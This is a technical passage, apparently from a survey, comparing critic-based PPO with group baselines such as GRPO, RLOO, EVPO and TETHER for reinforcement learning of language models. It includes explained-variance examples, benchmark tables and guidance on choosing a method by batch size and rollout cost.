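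All terminal runs lasted 200 updates, so a run with 512 rollouts per update used four times as many rollouts as one with 128. The experiments did not test GRPO with small batches and more updates, which might have narrowed the gap in total rollouts. PPO's critic was also given the hidden grading tests and the target state of each task. Wei and colleagues compared critics with and without this kind of information only in mathematics, so the terminal results may not hold for a critic without it.

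The experiments used one starting model per kind of language task and did not vary the critic's size. They measured alignment and noise scale directly only in the control tasks. The language-model comparison covers only PPO and GRPO, so it does not show whether log-ratio methods such as PRIME and VIMPO, or a probe like the one in POISE, would match a critic at small batch sizes.

### Using explained variance to switch the critic off

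Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, leave the critic in place but ignore it when its predictions are poor. They judge it by its explained variance:

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(R-V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

A critic that predicts every reward perfectly scores 1, and one that always predicts the same value scores 0. A negative score means that subtracting the critic's predictions makes the rewards more variable. The table shows what four critics would score after the first token of the toy example, where the variance of the reward is 0.25.

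| Predictions after A and after B | Explained variance | Mean squared advantage at $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 (correct) | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (no distinction) | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 (wrong order) | −0.28 | 0.32 |
| 1.1 and 0.5 (0.3 too high) | 0.36 | 0.25 |

EVPO uses the critic as a baseline when explained variance is positive and the group mean otherwise. Pan and colleagues prove that this makes the variance of the advantages no higher than using either baseline alone. The proof assumes that explained variance is known exactly, but the algorithm estimates it from a few rollouts. Explained variance also ignores a constant error, as the last row shows. The critic in that row has the same explained variance as the correct one but works no better as a baseline than the constant 0.5.

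The next table gives the best success rate of each method during training, in percent, measured on 32 tasks with 16 attempts each.

| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.5 | 33.2 |
| GRPO | 15.6 | 23.4 | 14.3 | 37.9 |
| PPO | 31.4 | 61.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 |
| EVPO | 60.4 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 41.6 |

PPO did much better than GRPO on the three tasks with several turns and about as well in mathematics, which fits the pattern that Wei and colleagues found. EVPO beat both everywhere, but the smaller gains are uncertain with only 32 tasks. Much of its lead over PPO may come from the start of training, when the critic was still poor. On Sokoban and FrozenLake, pretraining the critic for 200 steps also made PPO learn faster, and the main comparison does not include PPO with that pretraining. Switching at an explained variance of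 0 worked better than at −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 or 0.2. EVPO saves no memory, because it keeps training the critic even when the policy update doesn't use it.

Implementers of EVPO have to choose which token's prediction to put into the formula for each rollout, because the pseudocode leaves this out. The prediction at the prompt won't work, since it is the same for every rollout and the formula would always give 0. Implementers also have to handle the case where all rollouts for a prompt earn the same reward, which makes the formula divide by zero.

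A critic can have high explained variance and still assign credit poorly, as Kazemnejad and colleagues found. Explained variance is even less informative when it compares predictions with bootstrapped targets instead of observed rewards. In the stress test by Qi and colleagues, it rose to nearly 1 while training was unstable, because the targets consisted largely of the critic's own predictions.

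### Mixing baselines and training on single rollouts

Venkatraman and colleagues propose TETHER, a gradual alternative to switching. Its baseline is $(1-\rho)$ times the leave-one-out mean plus $\rho$ times the critic's prediction. If the other rollouts average 0.4, the critic predicts 0.7 and $\rho$ is 0.5, the baseline is 0.55. The weight $\rho$ starts at 0 and follows the mixture that best predicted the rewards in earlier batches. Fitting it to the current batch would make the baseline depend on the rewards it is compared with. EVPO's switch has this flaw because it uses the current batch to choose the baseline.

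TETHER earned more training reward than the ordinary critic on all four tasks tested. Compared with the group mean, which uses no critic, it did better on reasoning puzzles and formal proofs, tied on the program task and did worse on Sudoku. It therefore limits the damage from a poor critic but isn't guaranteed to do better than using no critic.

A group baseline has another drawback when rollouts vary widely in length. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO cannot use any rollout until the whole group has finished, by which time the policy may have changed. A critic can score each rollout as soon as it ends. But *Li²SAO* (2026) reports that a version of this method without large-scale critic pretraining lagged behind GRPO early on. Once the critic was accurate, it helped with long sequences of tool calls but added little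 on single-turn reasoning. Li²SAO therefore starts with group comparisons, then switches once to single rollouts with the critic.

Training with only one rollout per prompt does not strictly require a critic. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) does this asynchronously without a critic, and normalizes each rollout's contribution to limit the influence of long failed answers. It reports that this remains workable in long runs, with outdated rollouts and with large models.

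### Choosing by batch size, length, cost and reward

In the next table, "tested" means that experiments compared a critic with a group baseline in that kind of setting. "Inferred" means that the entry is a judgment based on results in similar settings.

| Task and reward | Cost per rollout | Small batches | Large batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics up to 4,096 tokens, pass/fail | Low | Critic, up to about 64 rollouts (tested) | Group baseline, from about 1,024 (tested) |
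| Mathematics with 8,000 to 24,000 tokens, pass/fail | Medium | Pretrained critic, at a few hundred rollouts (tested, but not at equal compute) | Group baseline, at several thousand (inferred) |
| Terminal agents up to 65,536 tokens, pass/fail | High | Critic with privileged inputs, 128 to 512 rollouts (tested, one run per setting) | Group baseline, at 2,048 (tested, one run per setting) |
| Open-ended answers, rubric scores | Medium | Critic (inferred) | Either, since the group baseline catches up (tested on one model at one batch size) |
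| Summaries and dialogue, reward-model scores | Low | RLOO (tested, but only against older critics) | RLOO (inferred) |
| Live interactions that cannot be repeated | High | Pretrained critic (inferred) | Critic or FlashREINFORCE (inferred) |

The batch sizes for short mathematics and terminal agents come from models with 3 and 4 billion parameters and may differ for larger models. The GPU-hours used to derive them also exclude sandbox processors, and tool fees or paid judges would add to the cost of each rollout. If these extra costs exceed the cost of the GPUs, a critic that reaches the same accuracy with a quarter of the rollouts is worth considering even for a large training budget.
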